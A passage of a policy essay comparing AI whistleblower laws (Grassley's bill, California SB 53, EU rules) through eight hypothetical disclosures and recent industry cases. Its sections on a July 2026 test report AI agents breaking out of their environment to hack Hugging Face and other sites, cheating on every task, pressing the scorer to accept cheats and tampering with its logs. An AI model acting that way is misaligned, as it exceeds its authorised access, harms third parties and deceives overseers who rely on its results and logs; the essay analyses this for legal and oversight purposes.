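The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Preemption caused the most controversy. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Her group had signed the 22-group letter supporting Grassley's bill. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called the package a "hard no" and a giveaway to the AI industry.

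Haworth overstates the reach of the draft, which expressly preserves general civil-rights and consumer laws. Her concern about rules states might want to write for model development is better founded.

Opposition extended beyond present-harm advocates. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the independent audits but thought states should continue to lead. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits and data-sharing rules because they might expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted the rules would mean much without federal staff to enforce them.

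All of these objections were to other parts of the package, so a group that wanted the whistleblower protections could still reasonably oppose it. The draft's defenders also had a reasonable case. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies and do little for consumers.

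Obernolte sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill and, as Bullock and Arnold note, was also the driving force behind the 2025 moratorium. Combining the two makes sense for someone who wants a single national rulebook with whistleblower protection in it, but people who expect states to do most of the regulating could see the same package as leaving insiders with little to report.

### What whistleblower groups still want

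Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but they think its protection comes too late for many workers. The bill makes a contract unenforceable against someone who has reported a danger, but a researcher still deciding whether to speak up may not know that. They want Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, under which a company breaks the law just by imposing an agreement that impedes reporting. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

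The bill protects people whom an employer pays, so it also may not help an outside evaluator, such as a researcher at an independent testing organisation, if the AI developer retaliates against her. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress changed that law in 2010.

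Gitau and colleagues also want protection for workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. They would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship as retaliation and let the worker stay in the country while her complaint is pending. To deter companies, they propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

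The bill does not explicitly protect people who refuse to do harmful work, a protection the AI Now Institute asked companies to provide in 2018. Gitau and colleagues propose a narrower right to refuse an order that a worker reasonably believes would break federal law or a state AI law. Under their proposal, an engineer could refuse to falsify a bias test, but not to work on a lawful military contract.

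## What each camp wants disclosed, tested on eight cases

A whistleblower law can protect most of the disclosures one camp wants and hardly any of the other's. Present-harm advocates mainly want evidence about people AI products have already hurt or cheated, while catastrophic-risk advocates mainly want to know what a model could do and whether its developer can control it. What they want overlaps most when a company has misled the public.

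### What present-harm advocates expect insiders to reveal

Present-harm advocates expect insiders to reveal bias, injury to children, labour abuse and unlawful use of data.

On bias, they want to learn about decisions that the victims cannot see. Katyal describes a 2016 news report that Facebook was guessing users' "ethnic affinity" and letting advertisers hide ads from some groups. Facebook initially defended the practice, but three months later it removed these categories from ads for housing, credit and jobs. Journalists uncovered the practice, but an employee who had helped build the categories could have raised the alarm before any advertiser used them. Katyal also notes that courts often refuse to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. A defendant's lawyer might then learn of mistakes in the software only if an engineer who knew about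 them came forward.

On data, Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2018 Wylie revealed a scheme to harvest about 50 million Facebook profiles and target their owners with political advertisements. He risked a lawsuit for breaking his nondisclosure agreements, and his account led to several federal inquiries.

Child-safety groups want companies to disclose internal research and rules that show what they knew, such as Meta's leaked guidelines on romantic chatbot conversations with children. J. Khadijah Abdurahman wanted a wider workers' movement that included content moderators and Uber drivers. Moderators could reveal what material they have to look at all day, and drivers could reveal how software sets their pay.

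### What catastrophic-risk advocates expect insiders to reveal

Catastrophic-risk advocates want whistleblowers to disclose dangerous capabilities, security failures, loss of control and false safety claims. The legislature's findings at the start of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks. William Saunders' testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is the kind of security disclosure these advocates value.

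*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more recent examples. Koch wrote it with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information, which the researchers deny. Koch and his co-authors complain that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. The public then learned that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. An employee who knew about it could have told the authorities sooner.

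Koch and his co-authors also object that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model was harder to monitor. OpenAI had published that fact itself, so nobody needed a whistleblower for it. An insider could still have revealed, for instance, whether staff had advised against the release.

The two camps also tend to have different evidence. Present-harm advocates can often use records of what a product has done to people, which are fairly easy to match to a statute. Catastrophic-risk advocates more often have a test result and an argument about what might happen next.

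### Eight disclosures under four rules

The table applies four rules to eight disclosures. It assumes the whistleblower works where the law applies, has reasonable grounds and reports to a government body on the law's list of recipients. For SB 53's danger rule, it also assumes she is a covered employee of a frontier developer. The last column shows what Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do if it became law.

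| Disclosure | California's general law (section 1102.5) | SB 53's danger rule | EU rule | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring model rejects older applicants | Yes | No | Partly, until hiring duties start in December 2027 | Usually |
| Chatbot known to harm minors | Probably, through consumer law | No | Probably | Yes |
| Company ignores its safety commitments | Yes, if they are in its SB 53 framework | Only if this creates a catastrophic risk | Only if the AI Act requires the same thing | Only if this is dangerous or breaks federal law |
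| Test agents escape but injure nobody | Probably, if they break into another system | Only with evidence of a catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Probably |
| Company conceals theft of a model | Yes | Only if the thief's use of it could be catastrophic | Probably, for the largest models | Yes, for a state-of-the-art model |
| Data labellers' trauma goes untreated | Only if this breaks workplace law | No | No, unless national law goes further | Doubtful |
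| Model gives expert help with a pathogen | No, unless the company lied or broke its framework | Yes | Yes, for the largest models if they are on sale or about to be | Yes |
| Company trains on pirated books | Probably, but trade secrecy is a risk | No | Yes, if it breaks the AI Act's copyright or disclosure duties | Yes |

### A hiring model that rejects older applicants

Federal and California law both forbid age discrimination in hiring, so an engineer who finds that a model rejects older applicants can usually name a statute. Section 1102.5 covers violations of state as well as federal law, which could matter if the model never sees applicants' ages.

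Suppose the model marks down everyone who graduated before 2000. Age discrimination is not a danger to public safety, public health or national security, so under Grassley's bill the employee would probably have to report it as a violation of federal law. Her employer could argue that there was no violation, because some federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot use the federal age-discrimination statute to challenge a neutral criterion just because it screens out more older people. Her belief that the model broke federal law might still be reasonable, but California's discrimination law would give her a stronger position.

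In Europe, until the AI Act's duties on hiring systems start, the engineer might be able to use data-protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. If the model rejects applicants and nobody reviews the results, she could report that under the Whistleblower Directive. But her report would have to be about the missing human review, and the age discrimination might only be background.

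SB 53's danger rule would not help her, however many people the model rejected, because the act's list of dangerous model behavior does not include discrimination.

### A chatbot known to harm minors

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had warned about the safety of children. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people could use OpenAI's products. In October 2025 Sam Altman had announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexually explicit conversations. According to Futurism, Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed the plan. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak and that it was not doing enough to keep teenagers away from adult content.

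TechSpot reports that OpenAI dismissed her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she raised. Both outlets rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

Her worry about teenagers was well founded. OpenAI later put the adult mode on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age check had mistaken minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million could have reached the adult mode if all of them had gone through the check. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had also unanimously opposed the plan. The evidence supporting her warning does not prove that OpenAI dismissed her for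 giving it.

Beiermeister's case is legally harder than one about a chatbot that is already hurting children, because she objected to a product that OpenAI had not released. Sexual conversations between adults and a chatbot are generally lawful, so her opposition to the adult mode alone might not have met section 1102.5's legal-violation standard. Her concern about children would have been a better basis for a claim.

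An employee with evidence that a released chatbot harms minors could rely on consumer law. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas accused OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection law, alleging that its chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resembled those that states had recently settled with Meta. The states may not win, but their lawsuits make it easier for an employee to show that she reasonably believed such practices were illegal.

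The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The European Commission says developers of AI agents may need to build in safeguards against significant harm of this kind. An employee could use this ban to report a chatbot that exploits lonely teenagers to keep them talking. A badly designed age check would be a weaker example because it is careless rather than exploitative, and she might do better to report it as a breach of consumer law.

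Grassley's bill would suit this disclosure well. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is a danger to public health, and if the company already knows about it, the employee can more easily argue that the company failed to respond. Beiermeister would have found that argument harder to make, because OpenAI could say that it responded by shelving the adult mode, although it did so after dismissing her.

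SB 53's danger rule does not help here, because a chatbot that harms children one at a time does not cause a single incident with more than 50 casualties, and encouraging self-harm does not clearly fit the act's list of dangerous conduct.

### Safety commitments that a company ignores

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that her company has ignored its framework.

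Outsiders can sometimes make the same accusation. In February 2026 a watchdog said OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a new model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A watchdog can compare a published framework with a published test report, but an employee may also know which tests the company planned and never ran.

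Employees can also check what a company leaves out of its published safety documents. California lets developers black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify any redactions and keep the full text for five years. If a company blacked out a failed test only because the result was embarrassing, an employee could report a violation that nobody outside the company could see.

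Other promises have much less legal force. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". If a company signed the accord and never hired an auditor, its employees might have no violation to report unless the company had lied about it. Grassley's bill would protect them only if skipping the audit meant failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or if the company had broken a federal law.

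Present-harm advocates have more trouble with broken promises, because SB 53's frameworks cover only catastrophic risk. If a company promises to test its hiring tool for bias every year and then stops, an employee in California would have to argue that the promise deceived customers.

### Agents that escape a test and injure nobody

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills. The agents had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. They broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test.

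Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating an incident they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with its logs.

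Section 1102.5 would probably protect an employee who reported the break-in. OpenAI had not intended the break-in, so it could argue that nobody had committed a crime, but the employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that someone had. Kleinschmidt (2026) reported in November, in *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, that California had sued OpenAI over the hacking. A coalition of state attorneys general had also accused the company of failing to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

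If OpenAI had caught the agents before they reached another company's computers, the employee could still have checked whether OpenAI had breached its safety framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the framework might be too vague for her to identify a breach.

The event may be too small for SB 53's danger rule. The act lists evading the developer's control as dangerous conduct, but a covered employee might have no grounds to expect harm above the catastrophic threshold. She could not count a fall in the value of a company's shares toward that threshold, because the act excludes lost equity value from property damage.

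The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might separately be reportable under SB 53, which requires developers to report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could reply that the tampering was aimed at a scoring system and did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. An employee who disagreed might reasonably believe that the company had failed to report an incident, and section 1102.5 would then protect her.

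The position in Europe is uncertain. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI verliert seine einzige Ethikerin*, a blog post by a consultant on the AI Act, argues that gaps in the EU rules leave the break-in uncovered. The act's exemption for pre-release testing supports that view. But the European Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the duties on the most advanced models address loss of control and "AI acting outside human control". An employee would have a better case if the escaped agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

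Under Grassley's bill, the employee could report the flaw in the test environment as a substantial and specific danger if she reasonably believed that OpenAI had failed to respond properly. The bill's clause on security lapses would help less, because it concerns someone acquiring the technology, and the agents' escape did not necessarily involve theft.

### Theft of a model that a company conceals

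Suppose hackers copy the weights of a company's best model and executives decide to tell nobody. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation of the law, and its text does not require that her employer committed the violation. An engineer who tells the FBI about the hackers is reporting a crime, even though her company is the victim.

But concealing the theft might be legal. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in two ways. The definition used to decide which incidents a company must report includes the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, while the one used to decide which employees are covered also includes theft that leads to property loss. A security engineer could therefore be covered because her job is to prevent such thefts, even though her employer has no duty to tell California's Office of Emergency Services when one happens.

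She could use SB 53's danger rule only if she had good reason to fear what the thief would do with the model. Losing weights worth more than $1 billion would not be enough by itself, because the damage has to come from an incident in which the model does something dangerous. She might succeed if the model could help make a biological weapon and the thief had shown an interest in one.

EU law would probably protect her if the model was among the largest, because developers of such models must keep them secure and report serious incidents. It also protects people who report attempts to conceal a breach. If the hackers got past good security, she would have to argue that the company broke the law by failing to report the theft.

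Grassley's bill fits this case best. LawAI reads the bill's security clause as covering lapses that could let outsiders steal model weights or a company's algorithmic secrets. The engineer would not have to predict casualties, though the clause might not cover the theft of an older model that was still dangerous.

### Trauma among data labellers

Data labellers sort and describe the material that companies use to train AI. Some spend their shifts looking at violence and child abuse so that a model can learn to recognise them. Suppose a team leader reports that her firm refuses to provide counselling to labellers who have developed symptoms of trauma.

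In California she would need reasonable cause to believe that the firm had broken a workplace-safety law or another rule. She might also have a claim against the AI company that used the labellers' work, because *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) counts some client companies that get workers through a labour contractor as employers. This could help a labeller whom an AI company removed from a project after a complaint, even if a different firm paid her wages. It would not help most labellers in Kenya or the Philippines.

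In March 2019, EU negotiators deliberately left worker protection out of the subjects covered by the Whistleblower Directive and asked the Commission to consider adding it later, according to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. A labeller could still write to the AI Office, whose online channel is open to contractors and suppliers, as AIWI notes. But the AI Office enforces the AI Act, which does not regulate labellers' working conditions.

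Grassley's bill covers any violation of federal law "committed during" the development of AI, and labelling is part of development. But the general duty in federal workplace-safety law concerns hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so psychological trauma fits it badly. The firm could also argue that a danger to its own staff is not a danger to public health. The team leader would have a better case if the firm had also withheld overtime pay.

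SB 53's danger rule would not protect her. Overall, this disclosure is the least protected of the eight, although labour abuse is a main concern of present-harm advocates.

### Expert help with a pathogen

A model that can give a novice expert-level help with a pathogen is the kind of danger legislators had in mind when they wrote SB 53. A covered employee who finds such a model can report it if she reasonably believes that the danger could pass the catastrophic threshold and that the information the model provides is not already public.

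SB 53's whistleblower section covers more models than its transparency rules, which apply only to a developer's models above the act's computing threshold. The whistleblower section applies to any of a frontier developer's foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data. An employee could therefore report a danger from her company's smaller chatbot. She probably could not use the section for a specialised model trained only on biological data, because it would not be a foundation model.

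EU law covers the danger if the model is among the largest and is on sale or about to be. The European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that developers of such models must address. Grassley's bill would also cover small models. Section 1102.5 is the weakest of the four here, because an honest company that follows a vague framework can release the model without breaking a law.

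### Training on pirated books

Copying books from a pirate website can infringe copyright, so an engineer who discovers that her company trained a model on such books can often cite a federal statute. Courts have not settled when this kind of training is fair use, but section 1102.5 requires only that she have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

Her larger problem is trade secrecy. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from making AI developers reveal their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the engineer gave the attorney general a list of the pirated books, her employer might claim it fired her for disclosing the list and invoke section 1102.5's exception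 for trade secrets.

The law that xAI challenged could help her, though. If a company published a description of its training data and left out the pirated books, she could report a breach of that law as well as a possible copyright violation.

The EU rule is clearer. The European Commission says every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. An engineer could report that the summary was false without having to prove that the training was illegal.

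Grassley's bill would cover the copyright violation and has no exception for trade secrets, but it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Her employer could argue that she broke the law by copying the files, so she would be wise to take no more than she needed.

SB 53's danger rule would not apply even if authors lost more than $1 billion, because the company, rather than the model, copied the books.

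### Which camp each rule serves better

SB 53's danger rule protects almost only disclosures that catastrophic-risk advocates want. It would not protect the disclosures about older applicants, harmed children, traumatised labellers or pirated books. Even among the catastrophic-risk cases, only the pathogen disclosure easily meets the rule, because a disclosure about an escape or a theft may not show how anyone would get hurt.

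Section 1102.5 serves present-harm advocates better because legislators have already banned much of the discrimination, deception and copying that these advocates want to expose. It has also helped catastrophic-risk advocates since SB 53 made it illegal for developers to make false safety claims or break their safety frameworks, but it still doesn't protect an honest warning about a lawful model.

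The EU rule could eventually serve both camps about equally, except on labour. For now it serves catastrophic-risk advocates better, because the duties on the largest models already apply and those on hiring systems do not.

Grassley's bill would protect the widest range of these disclosures for both camps. It slightly favours catastrophic-risk advocates, because they can report a danger without naming a law, while people who report discrimination usually have to cite a federal statute. The comparison depends somewhat on the examples. If the biased model were used to choose which neighbourhoods the police patrol, the EU's planned duties on policing systems might be more useful than the federal bill.

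### Disclosures that both camps want

Both camps want proof that a company has misled the public. A company might say that its chatbot is safe for teenagers when its own research shows otherwise, or that a model passed a biosecurity test it failed. An employee can compare the public statement with the internal result without having to predict a disaster or decide which kind of harm is worse, and a regulator needs less technical knowledge to understand the problem.

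These disclosures also fit existing law better than most warnings do. Consumer law covers many false claims about products. At a publicly traded company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect an employee whose report involves shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. SB 53 also bans false statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its framework, so an employee who knows that her company lied about bias would need a different law.

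A company can avoid making false statements about a risk by publishing nothing about it. SB 53 makes this harder for large frontier developers by requiring them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk tests, but it does not require them to publish tests for bias or harm to children. If companies also had to report on those subjects, an employee could report a false or missing result as a violation, and present-harm advocates would gain more from whistleblower protection.

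Both camps also want companies to disclose hidden incidents and broken safety promises, and sometimes the same employee has evidence relevant to both camps. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026. He says it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to speak to its leaders about safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports his claim that he had repeatedly warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could spread discrimination or information about weapons.

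Neither of Kim's warnings fits section 1102.5 easily. His discrimination warning concerned a chatbot that wrote racist text, not one that rejected job applicants, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect when he lost his job. Under Grassley's bill, his weapons warning could have qualified as reporting a substantial and specific danger, while his discrimination warning would still have needed to be based on a federal statute. One protected warning might have been enough, because he could win by showing that it contributed to his dismissal.

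## Who may speak, and to whom

A labour organiser and a biosecurity researcher can both want lawmakers to protect AI whistleblowers, but the organiser may be thinking of a content moderator in Nairobi and the researcher of a specialist who tests a company's safeguards for three weeks and then leaves. They may also disagree about whether a whistleblower should go to an official or to a newspaper. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed how much can depend on whom an employee talks to.

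### Data workers and staff of firms that use AI

J. Khadijah Abdurahman wanted the movement to protect technology workers to include content moderators as well as researchers. One argument for covering data workers is that they know things engineers don't. A labeller might know that her firm tells staff to mark slang common among Black speakers as abusive. The engineers who train a moderation model on her work receive only the finished labels, and may not know why the model later deletes so many harmless posts.

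Data workers can also report harm they have suffered themselves. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm, so a law that protected only OpenAI's own staff would not have covered them.

OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct requires suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and a channel for raising concerns, according to a letter to the company published by the Office of Senator Schatz. The letter asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. But a labeller who works for a supplier is not a party to its contract with OpenAI, so she probably could not enforce the code and would have to hope that OpenAI put pressure on the supplier.

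The argument for covering staff of firms that use AI is that harm often appears only after a developer has sold its product. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office notices that fraud-detection software keeps flagging women who live at the same shelter, because they share an address. The vendor's engineers may never find out, since the office keeps the case files. SB 53 would not help her because it applies only to frontier developers. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers the use of AI as well as its development, so it would cover her employer. She would still need to identify a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger.

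### Safety contractors and outside evaluators

Catastrophic-risk advocates have instead mostly pressed to protect contractors who work on safety and outside organisations that test models. LawAI notes that frontier companies often hire contractors for long engagements and important roles, including management. It adds that SB 53 does not protect testing organisations from retaliation, even if they are helping with a government investigation. A developer could therefore drop a testing organisation for telling California's attorney general what it had found.

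These outsiders sometimes see a great deal of a company's internal systems. One employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026.

A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop inviting the evaluator back, without having to fire anyone. One reader complained about this in a comment on the report by Wijk and colleagues about the Hugging Face break-in. The reader praised the investigators but argued that their access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill", while OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation.

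Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about what they saw, but it doesn't show whether they saw enough. A letter to OpenAI dated September 9, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI might have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

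A ban on retaliation would be hard to extend to outside evaluators whom a company stops hiring. A dismissal has a date and usually some paperwork, but an evaluator who never hears from a company again may not know whether it was punishing her, saving money or looking for different expertise. A rule against cancelling contracts would catch the most blatant cases. Requiring regular outside audits would probably do more, because the company would then have to give some outside evaluator access.

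### Whether one definition could cover everyone

Lawmakers could protect anyone who learns of a covered violation or danger through their work, whoever pays them. This would include labellers, caseworkers and evaluators. The EU's Whistleblower Directive comes close to this definition.

A wider definition of who may report would not give each group something to report. If California extended SB 53's danger rule to data labellers, a labeller still could not use it to report that her firm refused to treat traumatised staff, because that is not a catastrophic risk. If it extended section 1102.5 of the Labor Code to evaluators, they could report law-breaking but not a dangerous model that was legal. A coalition could therefore win a wider definition that helped only one of its members.

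Another difficulty is that California's Labor Code excludes the workers in Kenya. As LawAI explains, it governs only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. Congress could bar an American AI company from punishing a foreign supplier for complaints made by the supplier's workers, but a labeller in Nairobi would still need a lawyer in the United States to enforce the ban.

Remedies would have to vary too. An engineer may want her job and equity back, an evaluator needs access to the model, and a labeller who works through an online platform needs her account restored. Retaliation can also harm relatives. LawAI points out that SB 53, unlike the EU Directive, does not protect family members, although in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI. A researcher willing to risk her own job may keep quiet to protect her husband's.

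Employers in California worried that a broad definition of who was protected would confuse contractors' legal status and let insiders reveal proprietary information. Even Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended protecting a smaller group.

The worry about secrets is most serious for evaluators, who often work with competing companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the results of its own tests of OpenAI's monitoring. A careless evaluator could take one company's methods to another, but a law that protected only reports to the government would not protect that disclosure. The worry is much weaker for labellers, who rarely see a model's code or weights, and for caseworkers who know only what the software did to their clients.

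A single definition of who may speak therefore seems workable, as long as the law allows for differences in people's jobs, the kind of evidence they have and what they stand to lose.

### Regulators, evaluators and the press

The dispute over audience is harder to settle by drafting, because each audience is useful for different things. The table compares three audiences, and its last two columns describe SB 53's danger rule and Senator Grassley's bill.

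| Audience | What it can do | Main weakness | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Investigate and punish violations | May lack expertise, or power over a lawful danger | Protected, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected |
| Outside evaluator | Understand technical evidence and advise the company | Cannot compel the company, and may depend on it for access | Not on the list | Arguable in some cases |
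| Press or public | Put pressure on companies and lawmakers, and alert victims | Cannot keep details from attackers or competitors | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Protecting employees who report a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the report. SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger to a federal authority, but LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The employee could follow the law and reach an official who has no clear reason to investigate.

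### Why present-harm advocates have often gone public

Present-harm advocates have often relied on publicity because the conduct they opposed was legal, or because nobody was enforcing the law. No regulator could have ordered Google to abandon Project Maven on ethical grounds, but the company did so under pressure from employees' protests and press reports.

Publicity also reaches people who don't know that a product has hurt them, such as a woman who never saw a job ad because the advertiser hid it from her. A confidential report might lead an agency to investigate, but she wouldn't learn about the harm until the agency announced something.

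Evidence of present harms is usually safe to publish. If a newspaper reports that a hiring model marks down older applicants, discriminatory models do not become much easier to build. But publishing some evidence, such as chat logs in which a teenager discusses suicide, could hurt the person the whistleblower wants to protect.

Some in this camp would not go to a journalist first. Rumman Chowdhury thought whistleblowing of any kind should be a last resort, and Sonia Katyal's proposal depends on confidential disclosure to a lawyer or an official. Frances Haugen went to regulators and Congress as well as the press.

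Publicity can also fail to change the company. Platformer describes a common sequence in which employees speak to a reporter or sign an open letter, and the company then breaks up their team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Although the public has learned something, the company may have fewer people left who would notice the next problem.

### Secrecy and public warning among catastrophic-risk advocates

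Catastrophic-risk advocates have a stronger reason for confidentiality, because some of their evidence could help an attacker. A transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and so is a precise account of how to get past a system that monitors AI agents. William Saunders wanted employees to be able to call someone in government who understood the problem. The right-to-warn letter he signed would have protected trade secrets even when staff criticised a company openly.

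Even a careful recipient can be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company therefore has some legitimate reason to worry about what an evaluator stores, though its own security may be no better.

Others in this camp think secrecy is a large part of the problem. Koch and his co-authors argue that under voluntary self-policing, a frontier company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that companies alone still decide what to reveal about a safety incident. If a confidential report goes to an agency that cannot act, the public may never learn that there was a warning.

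Some of these advocates also want a change that no single regulator can order. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The break-in also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose dire public warnings caught lawmakers' attention. A private call to California's attorney general would not have served the purpose of the letter or the warnings.

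The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can often describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it. An employee can reveal that a model failed a biosecurity test and that executives plan to release it anyway, and give the transcript only to the authorities. But sometimes even a general description helps an attacker. If she announces that a company stores its model weights behind a weak password, thieves learn something useful even if she doesn't name the server. Computer-security researchers often handle this problem by warning the company privately and publishing after a deadline, commonly 90 days. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore the warning.

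A 90-day deadline would be useless if the company planned to release a dangerous model within days. The EU Directive sometimes protects people who go straight to the public in such emergencies. The fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter would also have permitted public disclosure, but normally only after other processes had failed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

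Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The three later wrote a letter that credits Wang with coining the term "pacing" for slowing down advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

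On September 12, Sam Altman said OpenAI would expand outside evaluators' access and called "employee-like access" for them "a great idea". On September 29, OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to independent audits or evaluations. Koch and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

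On October 8 the three published a four-page letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, they had addressed it to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, Safety Advisory Group, and Safety and Security Committee. They denied having "engaged with external parties outside the mandates of our jobs". They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to *The Information*, which had published an article on the subject on September 1.

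Much of the letter was about the people still at the company. The researchers said that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or restrict what evaluators could see. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere.

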